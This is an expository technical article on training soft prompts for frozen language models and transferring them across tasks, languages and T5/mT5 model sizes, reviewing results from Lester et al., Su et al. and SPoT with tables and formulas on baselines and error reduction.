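# Transfer of trained soft prompts across tasks, formats and model sizes

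## What a soft prompt is and what it means to transfer one

A soft prompt is a short sequence of trained vectors placed before a language model's input while the model's own weights stay fixed. It serves the same purpose as a written instruction, but its vectors need not correspond to any words. Gradient descent, the procedure used to train the model itself, sets their values directly. Researchers took up soft prompts around 2021 as a way to adapt one large model to many tasks using few resources, and soon began to transfer them, using a prompt trained for one task or model on another. When transfer works, it saves training time. It also bears on whether a good prompt brings out an ability the model already had or itself contains what the task requires.

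### Tokens, embeddings and the training objective

Before a language model processes a text, a fixed program splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a long list. The model's embedding table holds one vector of *e* numbers for each token on the list, where *e* is the embedding width. A text of *n* tokens therefore becomes a matrix *X* with *n* rows and *e* columns, from which the model computes its output.

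A written prompt adds rows to the matrix, but only rows that occur in the embedding table. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, dropped that restriction. They put a matrix *P* of *p* extra rows in front of *X* and let those rows take any values. The joined matrix [*P*; *X*], with *p* + *n* rows, then passes through the model as usual. Their name for the training procedure is prompt tuning. With θ for the model's weights and *Y* for the correct output, it amounts to

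$$\max_{P} \sum_{(X,Y)} \log \Pr\nolimits_{\theta}(Y \mid [P; X])$$

where the sum runs over the training examples and the maximum over *P* alone. At each step the training program works out how the probability of the right answer would change with each number in *P*. That takes a pass backwards through every layer of the model. The program then adjusts *P* and leaves θ as it was, which is why people call such a model frozen. In a classification task *Y* is a string that stands for the class, such as "positive" for a favourable film review; the usual term for this string is a verbalizer.

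In their original setup, Lester and colleagues used T5 but left out the task name that normally starts its input. The soft prompt was then the only part of the input that reliably marked the task, so some of what a trained prompt does may just be identifying the task.

### The models, the benchmarks and the size of a prompt

Most of the early experiments used two older model families, T5 and RoBERTa. T5, from Google, generates text from text and comes in five sizes (Small, Base, Large, XL and XXL), ranging from tens of millions of weights to 11 billion. RoBERTa, released in 2019, fills in blanks of one token or a fixed number of tokens, so it can't handle tasks with free-form answers. GLUE is a collection of English language-understanding tasks, such as detecting paraphrases and judging sentiment. SuperGLUE is a later collection of eight harder tasks.

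T5 was trained to restore missing stretches of text, so it started every output with a special marker. Lester and colleagues suspected that a prompt alone would have difficulty overriding this behavior, so they trained each model size once for up to 100,000 more steps on continuing plain text before freezing it.

T5 XXL has an embedding width of 4,096, so a 5-token prompt has 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 trained numbers, or roughly one for every 540,000 of the model's 11 billion weights. The 100-token prompt that Lester and colleagues used by default has 409,600 numbers, still about 27,000 times fewer than the model. However, small prompts lengthen the input and often take far longer to train than the full model does. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (Lialin, Deshpande and colleagues, 2023), a survey of methods for adapting models by training few parameters, classes soft prompts with the methods that add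 new parameters and leave the old ones unchanged.

The same method is still used on models newer than T5. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) applies it to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes both images and text, and places the trained vectors between the two. Prompts of one to three tokens, averaging 7,168 trained numbers, matched the best result of LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the model's weight matrices. Both scored 14.2 on a 0–100 scale for finding objects in images, using ten labelled images per domain. These are single runs, and scores varied by 20 to 28% with the random seed, so the results support little more than a claim that the two methods perform equally well.

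### Three kinds of reuse

*On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments on 17 tasks that cover every kind of soft prompt transfer. The kinds differ in what the experimenter may still train after the source prompt is finished, which affects what we can conclude from a good score.

**Direct reuse** means running the trained prompt on a new task without training it further. The prompt is not trained on any labelled examples from the target task, so anything it contributes to the target score was learned from the source task.

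**Transfer by initialization** uses a prompt trained on another task as the starting point for more prompt tuning on the target. Lester and colleagues had tried starting from random numbers, the embeddings of common words, and the embeddings of the class labels. Tuning on the target's own examples changes the prompt, so a high final score alone is little evidence that the transfer helped. A higher final score than other starting points reach, or the same score in fewer steps, is better evidence.

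**Prompt translation** maps a prompt from one model's embedding space into another's. It is needed because copying a prompt directly usually fails, most obviously because the two models' embeddings can differ in width. In the Llama family, the width grows from 2,048 in the model with 1 billion weights to 16,384 in the one with 405 billion. A 5-token prompt for the small model is a 5 × 2,048 matrix, so it can't be stacked on top of the large model's input matrix, whose rows have 16,384 entries. Padding the prompt's rows with zeros would make the widths match, but it wouldn't solve any other problem with copying.

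T5 XXL and Qwen3-VL-8B both have a width of 4,096, so a soft prompt trained for one would fit into the other, but there is no reason to expect it to do anything useful there. The order of the columns in an embedding table is arbitrary. If you shuffled a trained model's 4,096 columns and rearranged the weights in every layer to match, the model would still give the same output for every text, but a soft prompt trained before the shuffle would have its numbers in the wrong places. Two models trained separately differ by at least this much, and generally by a lot more.

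Su and colleagues therefore trained a projector, a small two-layer network that takes in all the vectors of a RoBERTa prompt at once and produces a prompt for T5 XXL. The projector must itself be trained on at least one task using the target model, so a translated prompt carries information from both the original prompt and the projector's training. A translated prompt can also serve as the starting point for further tuning. Closely related models may be an exception to the rule against copying prompts unchanged from one model to another. In one case in *Your Model Already Knows*, prompts copied unchanged into a newer Qwen model raised its detection score by 0.8 points.

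### What to compare a transferred prompt with

A transferred prompt's score on the target task is almost meaningless without a baseline. The least demanding baseline is the frozen model given only the input, with no prompt. A low score without a prompt is weak evidence that the model can't do the task, because in a setup like that of Lester and colleagues, nothing in the input specifies the task.

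The random-prompt control is the target's score with an untrained prompt of random numbers in front of the input. It keeps the extra rows but removes whatever training put into them. The remaining baseline is the score with a prompt trained from scratch on the target, using the target's own labelled examples. This is what prompt tuning normally achieves there, though some transferred prompts have beaten it.

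The gap between these last two baselines varies a lot from task to task, as four results that Su and colleagues report for T5 XXL illustrate. Accuracy is in percent, and the last column is the ratio of the two before it.

| Target task | Random prompt | Prompt trained from scratch | Random as share of trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (sentiment of film reviews) | 49.7 | 96.5 | 52% |
| Laptop (sentiment of laptop reviews) | 19.8 | 76.6 | 26% |
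| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 31.8 | 90.5 | 35% |
| MRPC (are two news sentences paraphrases?) | 67.0 | 86.3 | 78% |

The last column matters because Su and colleagues report direct reuse as a percentage of the score of a prompt trained from scratch. A transferred prompt that reached 78% of that score on MRPC would have achieved nothing, while 78% on the laptop task would be a large effect. (About two thirds of MRPC's pairs are paraphrases, so a model that gives the same answer every time already scores near 67.) A fairer measure is the share of the gap that the transferred prompt closes:

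$$\frac{\text{transferred} - \text{random}}{\text{from scratch} - \text{random}}$$

On MRPC the whole gap is 19.3 points, and a transferred prompt with a score of 77 would close about half of it.

### Elicited or taught

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes eliciting an ability from teaching one, and the interpretation of all these experiments depends on that distinction. Training elicits an ability when it surfaces structure that was already in the model but hard to access, and teaches one when it encodes predictive structure that the model lacked. Performance before training cannot separate the two cases, because a dormant ability and an absent one can produce the same score. Donoway and colleagues are discussing the training of model weights. The distinction is sharper in one respect for soft prompts, because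 the weights do not change and anything taught must therefore be stored in *P*.

The main argument for elicitation is that *P* is small, and picking out one ability among those a model already has can take very little information. Donoway and colleagues give the example of "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "2 × 2" and "a simple addition problem" are all correct responses. A model that can produce any of them needs only information about which kind of answer is wanted, and a single example may provide it.

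Experiments on trained weights support the same conclusion. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A 5-token prompt on T5 XXL has a parameter count within that second range. According to *Bits That Count* (2026), elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching does to reach comparable performance.

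20,480 numbers are few compared with 11 billion, but at 16 bits each they take up about 40 kilobytes, enough for many pages of text. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tested how much of this kind of capacity a model can use. For each chosen passage, they trained a single input vector until a frozen Llama-3.1-8B reproduced the text. They recovered up to 1,568 tokens of book text with at least 99% of the tokens correct.

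A model can guess much of a book from the preceding words, so the researchers repeated the test with random strings of words, which pretraining doesn't help it predict. The model still reproduced up to 792 tokens from one vector. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, which fits a proof in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) that the amount a transformer can memorize from a prompt grows at most linearly with the prompt's length. These results don't show that ordinary prompt tuning stores facts in the prompt, and reciting a passage is different from having a skill. But they do mean that a soft prompt's low parameter count isn't enough to settle what it stores.

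Some cases fit neither description well. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, proposes measuring how accessible a behaviour is to a model by the number of soft tokens needed to produce it. On small Pythia models (70 to 410 million weights), four trained tokens were enough to make the model repeat a one-token string almost perfectly. When the task was predicting chess moves, the 70-million-weight model's loss, a measure of prediction error, fell from 2.99 with no prompt to 0.99 with 512 tokens, but even the best model struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suggests that these models had no real chess ability, only existing mechanisms that a long prompt could repurpose to get surface features right, such as the formatting of moves. Better scores can therefore come from format alone, and a transferred prompt may carry little else.

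The ordinary tokens nearest to each trained vector also suggest a mixture. Lester and colleagues often found the class labels among these tokens. For a prompt trained on BoolQ, a SuperGLUE task of yes/no questions, they frequently found "science", "technology" and "engineering", and about a fifth of BoolQ's questions concern nature or science. The prompt seems to retain some trace of its training data, though nearest neighbours are a loose guide to what a vector does inside the model.

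Testing a soft prompt on a task it was not trained on can help show whether it brings out a general ability or stores particulars of its training data. Suppose a prompt trained on film reviews is used unchanged on laptop reviews. If it brings out a general ability to judge sentiment, it should score close to a prompt trained on laptop reviews. On a task that needs some other ability, it should do about as well as a prompt made of random numbers. If it instead stores particulars, such as the film vocabulary that went with each label, its score on laptop reviews should fall towards that of the random prompt, and fall further the less the two vocabularies overlap.

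Successful transfer to a new task is evidence against the prompt having stored details specific to its training task, but it doesn't show that the prompt elicited an ability the model already had. A prompt that had stored a general rule for sentiment, one the model lacked, would transfer just as well. Failure is also ambiguous, because a prompt that makes the model answer "positive" or "negative" scores zero on a task whose verbalizers are "yes" and "no", even if the model has judged every example correctly.

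## One prompt at five model sizes and on unfamiliar text

If soft prompts mostly bring out abilities that a model already has, they should work better on larger models, which tend to have more abilities. Lester and colleagues compared prompt tuning with full fine-tuning, in which gradient descent changes every weight. They tested all five sizes of T5, from 77 million to 11 billion weights, and trained new prompts for each size.

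The researchers trained each prompt on a single SuperGLUE task for 30,000 steps, with 32 examples per step, and ran every configuration three times. They used a T5 release pretrained only on unlabelled text, so a prompt could not succeed just by pointing the model to a task it had already been trained on. For comparison, they fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each task. They also fine-tuned one copy on all eight tasks together, which was a stronger baseline.

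On the smaller models prompt tuning fell short of full fine-tuning. The gap narrowed as the models grew, and at 11 billion weights the prompts matched even the copy trained on all eight tasks. (The researchers picked each prompt's best checkpoint on the same examples for which they report scores, which flatters the prompts slightly.)

Written prompts designed for GPT-3 scored far lower on the T5 models than on GPT-3 models of similar size. With soft prompts, T5 Large, which has 783 million weights, beat GPT-3 with 175 billion. The comparison favors T5, because GPT-3 was given only a few worked examples per task, while the soft prompts were trained on whole datasets. Still, the results show that a poor score with a written prompt is weak evidence of what the same frozen weights can do.

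### Prompt length and starting point

Lester and colleagues then varied one setting at a time. They tried prompts of 1, 5, 20, 100 and 150 tokens. Most model sizes needed more than one token to do well and gained little beyond 20, but the 11-billion-weight model gave strong results with a single token.

Counting in tokens exaggerates this difference. The embedding width grows from 512 in T5 Small to 4,096 in T5 XXL, so one T5 XXL vector has as many numbers as eight T5 Small vectors. Even so, a 20-token prompt for T5 Small has 10,240 numbers, and T5 XXL worked with fewer than half as many.

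Lester and colleagues also compared three ways to initialize the prompt. On the smaller models, class labels worked best and random numbers worst, with large gaps between them. On T5 XXL the gaps disappeared.

This matters for transfer by initialization, because a prompt trained on another task is one more starting point. If random numbers lead to the same final score as carefully chosen embeddings, a transferred prompt has little room to raise that score. It has more room to improve the scores of smaller models.

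All three kinds of prompt had the full training set and 30,000 steps, but a transferred prompt might need less data or fewer steps. Needing fewer steps could save time, since a 100-token prompt for T5 XXL took almost four hours on average to converge on BoolQ. Prompts with equal scores can also differ in which examples they get wrong. Five prompts trained for each task on T5 XXL averaged 90.5 on SuperGLUE, while a majority vote among them scored 91.3, so they must have made partly different mistakes.

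The pretraining test is the most informative about ability. When Lester and colleagues skipped T5's extra training on continuing plain text, the Base, Large and XL models did worse than T5 Small. On many tasks these three sizes never learned to output an allowed label and scored 0%. They most often copied part of the input or produced nothing.

The extra training, about a tenth as long as the original pretraining, made prompt tuning reliable at every model size, though T5 XXL worked well even without it. The training contained no labelled examples of the tasks, so it probably did not teach the models to answer yes/no questions or recognize entailment. It seems more likely that the models could already do much of this but the prompts could not get them to answer in the required form.

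### Questions and paraphrases from other sources

Lester and colleagues also trained prompts on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, and ran them unchanged on six other question-answering datasets. They did the same with fully fine-tuned models. The scores are F1, which here gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one, and the ± figures are standard deviations over three runs.

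| Dataset | Source of the text | Full fine-tuning | Soft prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (training task) | Wikipedia | 94.9 ± 0.2 | 94.8 ± 0.1 | −0.1 |
| TextbookQA | textbooks | 54.3 ± 3.7 | 66.8 ± 2.9 | +12.5 |
| BioASQ | biomedicine | 77.9 ± 0.4 | 79.1 ± 0.3 | +1.2 |
| RACE | exams | 59.8 ± 0.6 | 60.7 ± 0.5 | +0.9 |
| RE | Wikipedia | 88.4 ± 0.1 | 88.8 ± 0.2 | +0.4 |
| DuoRC | films | 68.9 ± 0.7 | 67.7 ± 1.1 | −1.2 |
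| DROP | Wikipedia | 68.9 ± 1.7 | 67.1 ± 1.9 | −1.8 |

The prompt did better than full fine-tuning on four of the six new sets and worse on DuoRC and DROP. Lester and colleagues explain that full fine-tuning can adjust the model to accidental cues in its training data, while a prompt has less scope to do so. They expect the prompt's advantage to grow with the distance from SQuAD, and point out that DROP, like SQuAD, uses Wikipedia. DuoRC doesn't fit this explanation, since its text is about films.

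Almost all of the average advantage comes from TextbookQA. The mean difference over the other five sets is −0.1 points. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) gives more reason to doubt the advantage. It evaluated over 350 models on 16 question-answering datasets and found that parameter-efficient methods, as a group, brought no significant gain in robustness. In many cases, a model's score on its own kind of data was enough to predict its score on other kinds. The prompt and the fine-tuned model score nearly the same on SQuAD, so by that rule their scores should also be similar on the other sets, and they are on all but TextbookQA.

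The other exchange was between two paraphrase tasks, MRPC and QQP. MRPC uses pairs of news sentences, and QQP involves deciding whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates.

| Trained on | Tested on | Method | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | MRPC | Full fine-tuning | 73.1 ± 0.9 | 81.2 ± 2.1 |
| QQP | MRPC | Soft prompt | 76.3 ± 0.1 | 84.3 ± 0.3 |
| MRPC | QQP | Full fine-tuning | 74.9 ± 1.3 | 70.9 ± 1.2 |
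| MRPC | QQP | Soft prompt | 75.4 ± 0.8 | 69.7 ± 0.3 |

When trained on QQP and tested on MRPC, the prompt had higher accuracy and F1. In the other direction, it had slightly higher accuracy and lower F1, and both differences were about the size of the variation between runs.

The MRPC scores look less impressive next to a trivial baseline. On the MRPC validation set, a model that always answers "paraphrase" gets an accuracy of 68.4 and an F1 of 81.2, the same F1 as the fully fine-tuned model. The QQP prompt's accuracy is 7.9 points above that baseline. The prompt closed about half of the gap between the random-prompt and trained-prompt scores for MRPC in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning*, though the two setups differ and the figure is rough.

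So the prompts carried over something general about paraphrase. The evidence that they carry over more than full fine-tuning does is weaker and comes largely from one dataset.

### An English summarization prompt in other languages

A change of language is a harder test, because the generated answer must also be in the new language. Vu, Barua and colleagues (2022), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation*, trained 100-token prompts for summarizing English how-to guides, then tested them on guides in 17 other languages. They used mT5, a multilingual version of T5, in five sizes from 300 million to 13 billion weights. They scored each summary by its overlap with a reference summary and used a language detector to check its language.

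The table gives results for prompt tuning first and full fine-tuning second. The last two columns show the detector's average confidence, in percent, that the output was in the article's language.

| mT5 size | English score | Russian score | Thai score | Output in Russian | Output in Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 24.5 / 38.0 | 11.4 / 14.6 | 14.9 / 17.3 | 10.1 / 0.0 | 3.3 / 0.1 |
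| 580 million | 29.8 / 39.6 | 14.3 / 15.3 | 17.3 / 17.9 | 24.5 / 0.7 | 33.5 / 0.3 |
| 1.2 billion | 35.3 / 42.6 | 20.4 / 17.4 | 24.7 / 25.9 | 74.6 / 21.4 | 45.9 / 35.4 |
| 3.7 billion | 38.4 / 45.0 | 25.3 / 19.7 | 33.2 / 25.6 | 79.3 / 19.3 | 66.0 / 24.9 |
| 13 billion | 43.4 / 46.7 | 29.2 / 27.2 | 37.4 / 30.1 | 84.4 / 57.5 | 75.5 / 16.8 |

In English, the training language, prompts trailed full fine-tuning even at 13 billion weights, so the tie that Lester and colleagues found on SuperGLUE doesn't extend to every kind of task. In the other languages, prompts improved faster with size. They beat full fine-tuning in 1 of the 17 languages at the smallest size, 14 at 3.7 billion and 11 at 13 billion. At the largest size, they trailed by 8.9 points in Chinese and 5.2 in Hindi.

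Much of the difference between the methods comes from the language of the output. Two of the researchers, native speakers of Hindi and Vietnamese, each read 50 summaries per method from the largest model. The fully fine-tuned model often mixed English into its summaries, whereas the prompted model usually kept to one language, though occasionally that language was English. Once the English words were mentally translated, the Vietnamese summaries from the two methods were about equally good. Both methods transferred the ability to summarize, but fine-tuning impaired the choice of language more.

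Prompt length had a large effect on this choice. On the 580-million-weight model, the detector's confidence that summaries of Russian articles were in Russian was 83.4% with a one-token prompt and only 24.5% with 100 tokens. The longer prompt was much better at summarizing English. Its extra numbers seem to have captured both the task and the incidental fact that every training summary was in English. On the 13-billion-weight model, the same increase in length lowered confidence in Russian by only 9 points.

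For Thai, the best English-trained prompt on the largest model was 10 tokens long and scored 41.2, compared with 45.0 for a prompt trained on Thai summaries. Vu and colleagues report no random-prompt control, but copying the opening of the article scores 15.9. With that as the floor, the English prompt closes 87% of the gap to the Thai one. They chose the best checkpoint for each language using 250 examples in that language, which probably helped the English prompts, because their summaries in Russian and Thai got worse as training on English went on.

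The researchers also built prompts in two halves of 50 tokens, one for the language and one for the task. They trained the task half on English summaries, then replaced the English language half with a Russian or Thai one. On the 580-million-weight model, this raised the Russian score from 14.3 to 17.8 and the Thai score from 17.3 to 21.1. It made no real difference on the largest model, perhaps because that model needed less help to stay in the right language.

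They also tested the expectation that starting from an already trained prompt helps a large model less. They trained some prompts on English news text before training them to summarize. This raised the English score from 29.8 to 30.8 on the 580-million-weight model, and from 43.4 to 43.5 on the largest. In Thai, the largest model's score fell from 37.4 to 32.2 because more of its output was in English.

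Prompts mostly lose their advantage in other languages on tasks with short answers. On XQuAD, a multilingual version of SQuAD, prompts on the largest model scored 0.5 points below full fine-tuning in English but 4 to 5 points below it in Arabic, Russian, Thai and Chinese. The domain-shift results of Lester and colleagues would suggest the opposite.

*Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer using Prefix-Based Adaptation* (A, Sen and colleagues, 2025) trained soft prompts on English data for Llama 3.1 8B, a model not much smaller than T5 XXL. On Belebele, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the prompts beat LoRA in 11 of 13 languages grouped by script. But on XNLI, which tests entailment, they averaged 60.1% against LoRA's 74.4%.

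On XQuAD they averaged 33.6, well below the untuned model's 65.0. The English score also fell, from 79.3 to 54.5, so the training had failed even without a change of language. One possible cause is the learning rate of 0.003, a hundredth of the one Lester and colleagues used. Whatever the cause, prompt tuning doesn't always work well on a model of about ten billion weights.

### How many trained numbers a model needs

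Su, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Model Scaling on Parameter-efficient Tuning*, asked whether the effect of model size is specific to soft prompts. They compared prompt tuning with three other methods that train few parameters, on 11 tasks and the BERT, BLOOM and T5 model families. The methods' scores were closer together on larger models. On T5, the standard deviation between methods fell from 2.75 points at the smallest size to 1.72 at the largest.

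They then placed trainable parameters at arbitrary positions in the models and varied how many there were. Larger models needed fewer trainable parameters to match full fine-tuning, in line with what Lester and colleagues found. But larger models needed more to do better than guessing, with 800 to 7,900 for T5 Small and 7,900 to 8,500 for T5 XXL. Just past the number needed to beat guessing, scores jumped to 80–90% of those of full fine-tuning.

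Elicitation would produce a jump like that, because most of the performance would arrive at once when the model had enough information to identify the task. On T5, part of the jump may have a simpler explanation. Su and colleagues set the guessing level for T5 at 0% because it has to generate its answer as text, so crossing the threshold may only mean that the model has started to produce valid labels. But the output format can't explain why the same pattern appeared on BERT, which picks from a fixed set of labels and so starts from 50% on two-way tasks.

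The lower threshold also can't be a fixed property of the model. Lester and colleagues got good results on T5 XXL with a one-token prompt, which has 4,096 numbers, about half as many as Su and colleagues found necessary. Where the numbers are placed and how the model was prepared evidently matter too.

This weakens the inference that a larger model needs less conditioning because it already has the ability. Su and colleagues suggest that larger models may need less conditioning because they have more redundant parameters, and fewer independent adjustments are enough to adapt them. If so, a small model might have the same ability but be harder to steer towards it. The 300-million-weight mT5 scored 24.5 on English summaries with a prompt and 38.0 after full fine-tuning. Those scores alone don't show whether fine-tuning taught the model something new or reached something that the prompt could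 not. A single vector also isn't necessarily a small amount of conditioning, since Kuratov and colleagues stored hundreds of random words in one.

The amount of training data is better evidence of elicitation than the length of the prompt. In CB, a SuperGLUE task with 250 training examples, the model must decide whether a text entails a statement, contradicts it or does neither. A three-way label carries at most 1.58 bits of information, so all 250 labels carry fewer than 400 bits. Five prompts trained on these examples for T5 XXL averaged 99.3% on 56 examples outside the training set. The exact figure means little, because the set is so small and was also used to pick the checkpoint. Still, 400 bits seem too few to teach a model to recognize entailment if it couldn't already. This argument applies only to T5 XXL and doesn't show that the smaller models lacked the ability.

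Soft prompts trained on larger models did not transfer more widely across tasks either. Su and colleagues trained soft prompts on one task and reused them unchanged on others, after giving all the tasks a common set of labels so that mismatched wording could not cause a failure. Reuse generally worked between tasks of the same type, such as two sentiment tasks. It mostly failed between tasks of different types, on the largest T5 and BERT models as well as on the smallest.

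## Starting a new task from another task's prompt

A prompt that fails on a new task when reused unchanged may still be a good place to start training for that task. Vu, Lester and colleagues (2021), in *SPoT*, tested this on all five sizes of T5. (SPoT is short for "soft prompt transfer", and several of the same researchers later ran the cross-lingual summarization experiments.) Their procedure has three steps:

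1. Train a 100-token prompt on a source task, or on a mixture of source tasks, starting from the embeddings of common words.
2. Keep the checkpoint, or saved copy, that scores best on the source's validation set, which is a set of labelled examples left out of training.
3. Use that checkpoint as the starting values of a new prompt and train it on the target task's own examples. Save a checkpoint every 500 steps and again keep the best one.

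In the main experiments, each stage took 262,144 steps, almost nine times the 30,000 that Lester and colleagues used. For comparison, the researchers also trained prompts from scratch on each target task. They initialized these prompts with the embeddings of the class labels and filled the remaining positions with those of common words.

### What a GLUE prompt adds on T5 Base

The best source for T5 Base (220 million weights) was a mixture of the eight GLUE tasks. The table gives average scores with short and long training.

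| Starting point | Steps per stage | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and common words | 30,000 | 78.4 | 63.1 |
| Labels and common words | 262,144 | 81.2 | 66.6 |
| GLUE prompt | 30,000 | 82.0 | 70.7 |
| GLUE prompt | 262,144 | 82.8 | 73.2 |

With long training, starting from the GLUE prompt raised the SuperGLUE average from 66.6 to 73.2, a gain of 6.6 points. The 10.1-point gain in Vu and colleagues' summary compares a transferred prompt with long training to a from-scratch prompt with short training, so about a third of it comes from the extra training steps.

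Extra training steps can't explain the rest of the gain. Two stages of 30,000 steps reached 70.7, while 262,144 steps from scratch reached only 66.6. Transfer also made the short runs more consistent. On GLUE, the standard deviation over three runs was 1.7 points when starting from scratch and 0.2 when starting from the GLUE prompt.

RTE, an entailment task, belongs to both GLUE and SuperGLUE, so the GLUE prompt had already been trained on one of the eight SuperGLUE tasks. This overlap probably matters little, since a prompt trained only on MNLI, which is not in SuperGLUE, reached 72.6.

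### Why the gain is smaller on the largest model

Transfer seems to help less on the largest model, and Lester and colleagues found that other starting points also had less effect there. The gain from transfer was 10.1 points on T5 Base and 2.4 on T5 XXL. However, prompts trained from scratch were already much better on T5 XXL than on T5 Base, which left less room for improvement.

One way to allow for this is the relative error reduction, which Vu and colleagues use for single tasks. It is the share of the distance to a perfect score that the transferred prompt covers:

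$$\frac{\text{transferred} - \text{from scratch}}{100 - \text{from scratch}}$$

The next table applies it to the SuperGLUE averages. The last column shows how many points full fine-tuning gained when it also started with training on the GLUE tasks.

| T5 size | From scratch | From GLUE prompt | Gain | Relative error reduction | Gain in full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 59.8 | 64.5 | 4.7 | 12% | 1.8 |
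| Base | 63.1 | 73.2 | 10.1 | 27% | 5.5 |
| Large | 74.5 | 82.7 | 8.2 | 32% | 3.2 |
| XL | 79.2 | 88.7 | 9.5 | 46% | 4.9 |
| XXL | 88.8 | 91.2 | 2.4 | 21% | 0.2 |

If transfer had removed 27% of the errors on T5 XXL, as it did on T5 Base, the gain would have been 3.1 points. By this estimate, the stronger baseline explains about 7.0 of the 7.7 points by which the gain shrank. It may explain all 7.7, because the human score on SuperGLUE's test set is 89.8, so 100 is probably out of reach, and a lower ceiling would raise the error reduction on T5 XXL relative to that on T5 Base.

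The error reduction doesn't follow a steady trend with model size either. It rises up to T5 XL and falls at T5 XXL, and it is lowest for the smallest model. Full fine-tuning also gained almost nothing from GLUE on T5 XXL, so whatever limits the gain there isn't specific to soft prompts.

The 2.4-point gain may be too high. Lester and colleagues' own five prompts per task for T5 XXL averaged 90.5, compared with 88.8 for the from-scratch prompts here. The gain would be only 0.7 points measured against the higher baseline, though the two setups may not match in every detail.

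On SuperGLUE's hidden test set, T5 XXL with transferred prompts scored 89.2, and a fully fine-tuned T5 of the same size scored 89.3. This is a good result for the method as a whole, but it doesn't confirm the gain from transfer, because Vu and colleagues report no test score for prompts trained from scratch.

### Which source tasks helped and which did harm

The choice of source tasks strongly affected the results. On T5 Base with long training, starting from a prompt trained only on SQuAD gave 72.0 on SuperGLUE, close to the 73.2 from the GLUE mixture. Adding five more question-answering datasets to SQuAD cut this to 68.4, and a mixture of all 55 labelled datasets plus unlabelled web text gave 67.9. A mixture of three translation tasks (65.3) and one of six commonsense-reasoning tasks (64.0) both did worse than no transfer (66.6). Vu and colleagues suggest that tasks in a mixture can interfere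 with one another.

Surprisingly, starting from a prompt trained on all eight SuperGLUE tasks together did not improve results on those same tasks, which averaged 66.6. The researchers attributed this to the datasets' small size. Another possible reason is that they mixed the datasets in proportion to size, so about 70% of the examples came from ReCoRD, in which the model fills in a name missing from a statement about a news article.

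"SPoT: Better Frozen Model Adaptation through Soft Prompt Transfer" tested source tasks one at a time, pairing each of 16 source tasks with each of 10 target tasks that had fewer than 10,000 training examples. It ran all 160 pairs three times on T5 Base, training the prompt on the target task for 100,000 steps in each run.

The largest relative error reduction was for MNLI as the source and CB, the small three-way entailment task, as the target. The score rose from 92.7 to 97.0:

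$$\frac{97.0 - 92.7}{100 - 92.7} = \frac{4.3}{7.3} = 58.9\%$$

CB has only 56 validation examples, so the whole improvement is two or three more correct answers per run. Relative error reduction makes such a change look large when the baseline score is already close to 100.

Some of the other large gains came from sources that have little obvious connection with the target:

- ReCoRD raised WSC, which asks what a pronoun refers to, from 71.5 to 77.2.
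- CxC, which rates how similar two image captions are, raised WiC from 63.6 to 70.2. In WiC the model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.
- SQuAD raised MRPC, the news paraphrase task, from 86.1 to 88.7.

By a count of the published scores, transfer raised the target score in 93 of the 160 pairs, lowered it in 60 and left it unchanged in 7. The average score over all pairs was 74.7, the same as training from scratch, so a source picked at random would have brought no gain on average. CB was the worst-affected target. 14 of the 16 sources lowered its score, and ReCoRD lowered it from 92.7 to 74.1.

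MNLI was the only source that helped on every target. Using its prompt for all ten would have given an average of 78.6.

### Predicting transfer from similar prompts

Trying every source task takes a lot of compute, so Vu and colleagues looked for a way to predict which ones would help. They used each task's trained prompt as a task embedding, a vector that describes the task. They trained a prompt for 10,000 steps on each task and compared the resulting vectors. Using the same number of steps for every task worked better than using each task's best checkpoint, perhaps because prompts at different stages of training are harder to compare.

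The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. A prompt has many vectors, so the researchers tried two ways of combining them. With *p* tokens per prompt, and *e* with superscripts 1 and 2 for the token vectors of the two prompts, the formulas are

$$\cos\Big(\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i} e^1_i,\; \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j} e^2_j\Big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{p^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\cos\big(e^1_i, e^2_j\big)$$

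The formula on the left averages each prompt's vectors and then compares the two averages. The one on the right compares every vector in one prompt with every vector in the other and averages the results. When a prompt of two equally long vectors at right angles is compared with itself, the left formula gives 1 and the right gives (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.5. Neither formula accounts for token order, which can affect what the model does.

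Related tasks ended up close together. The three sentiment tasks formed a cluster, as did the two paraphrase tasks and the three commonsense tasks. Separate training runs on the same task also gave similar prompts. QNLI, an entailment task built from SQuAD, was not close to SQuAD, and Vu and colleagues conclude that the embeddings reflect the type of task more than the subject of the text.

The answer format could explain much of this. The entailment tasks split into MNLI and CB, which have three labels, and DocNLI and RTE, which have two. The question-answering tasks split similarly into those with free-text answers and those with yes/no answers.

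For each target, the researchers then ranked 48 source prompts (three for each of the 16 tasks) by similarity. Starting from the most similar prompt raised the average over the ten targets from 74.7 to 76.7 with the right-hand formula and to 76.2 with the left-hand one. Trying the three most similar prompts and keeping the best result gave 77.5, and doing the same with all 48 gave 80.7.

Similarity is therefore somewhat informative, since a random source would have gained nothing. But always starting from MNLI would have given 78.6, with no ranking and only one training run per target. Choosing MNLI relies partly on hindsight, although earlier work on fine-tuning had already found it to be a helpful source.

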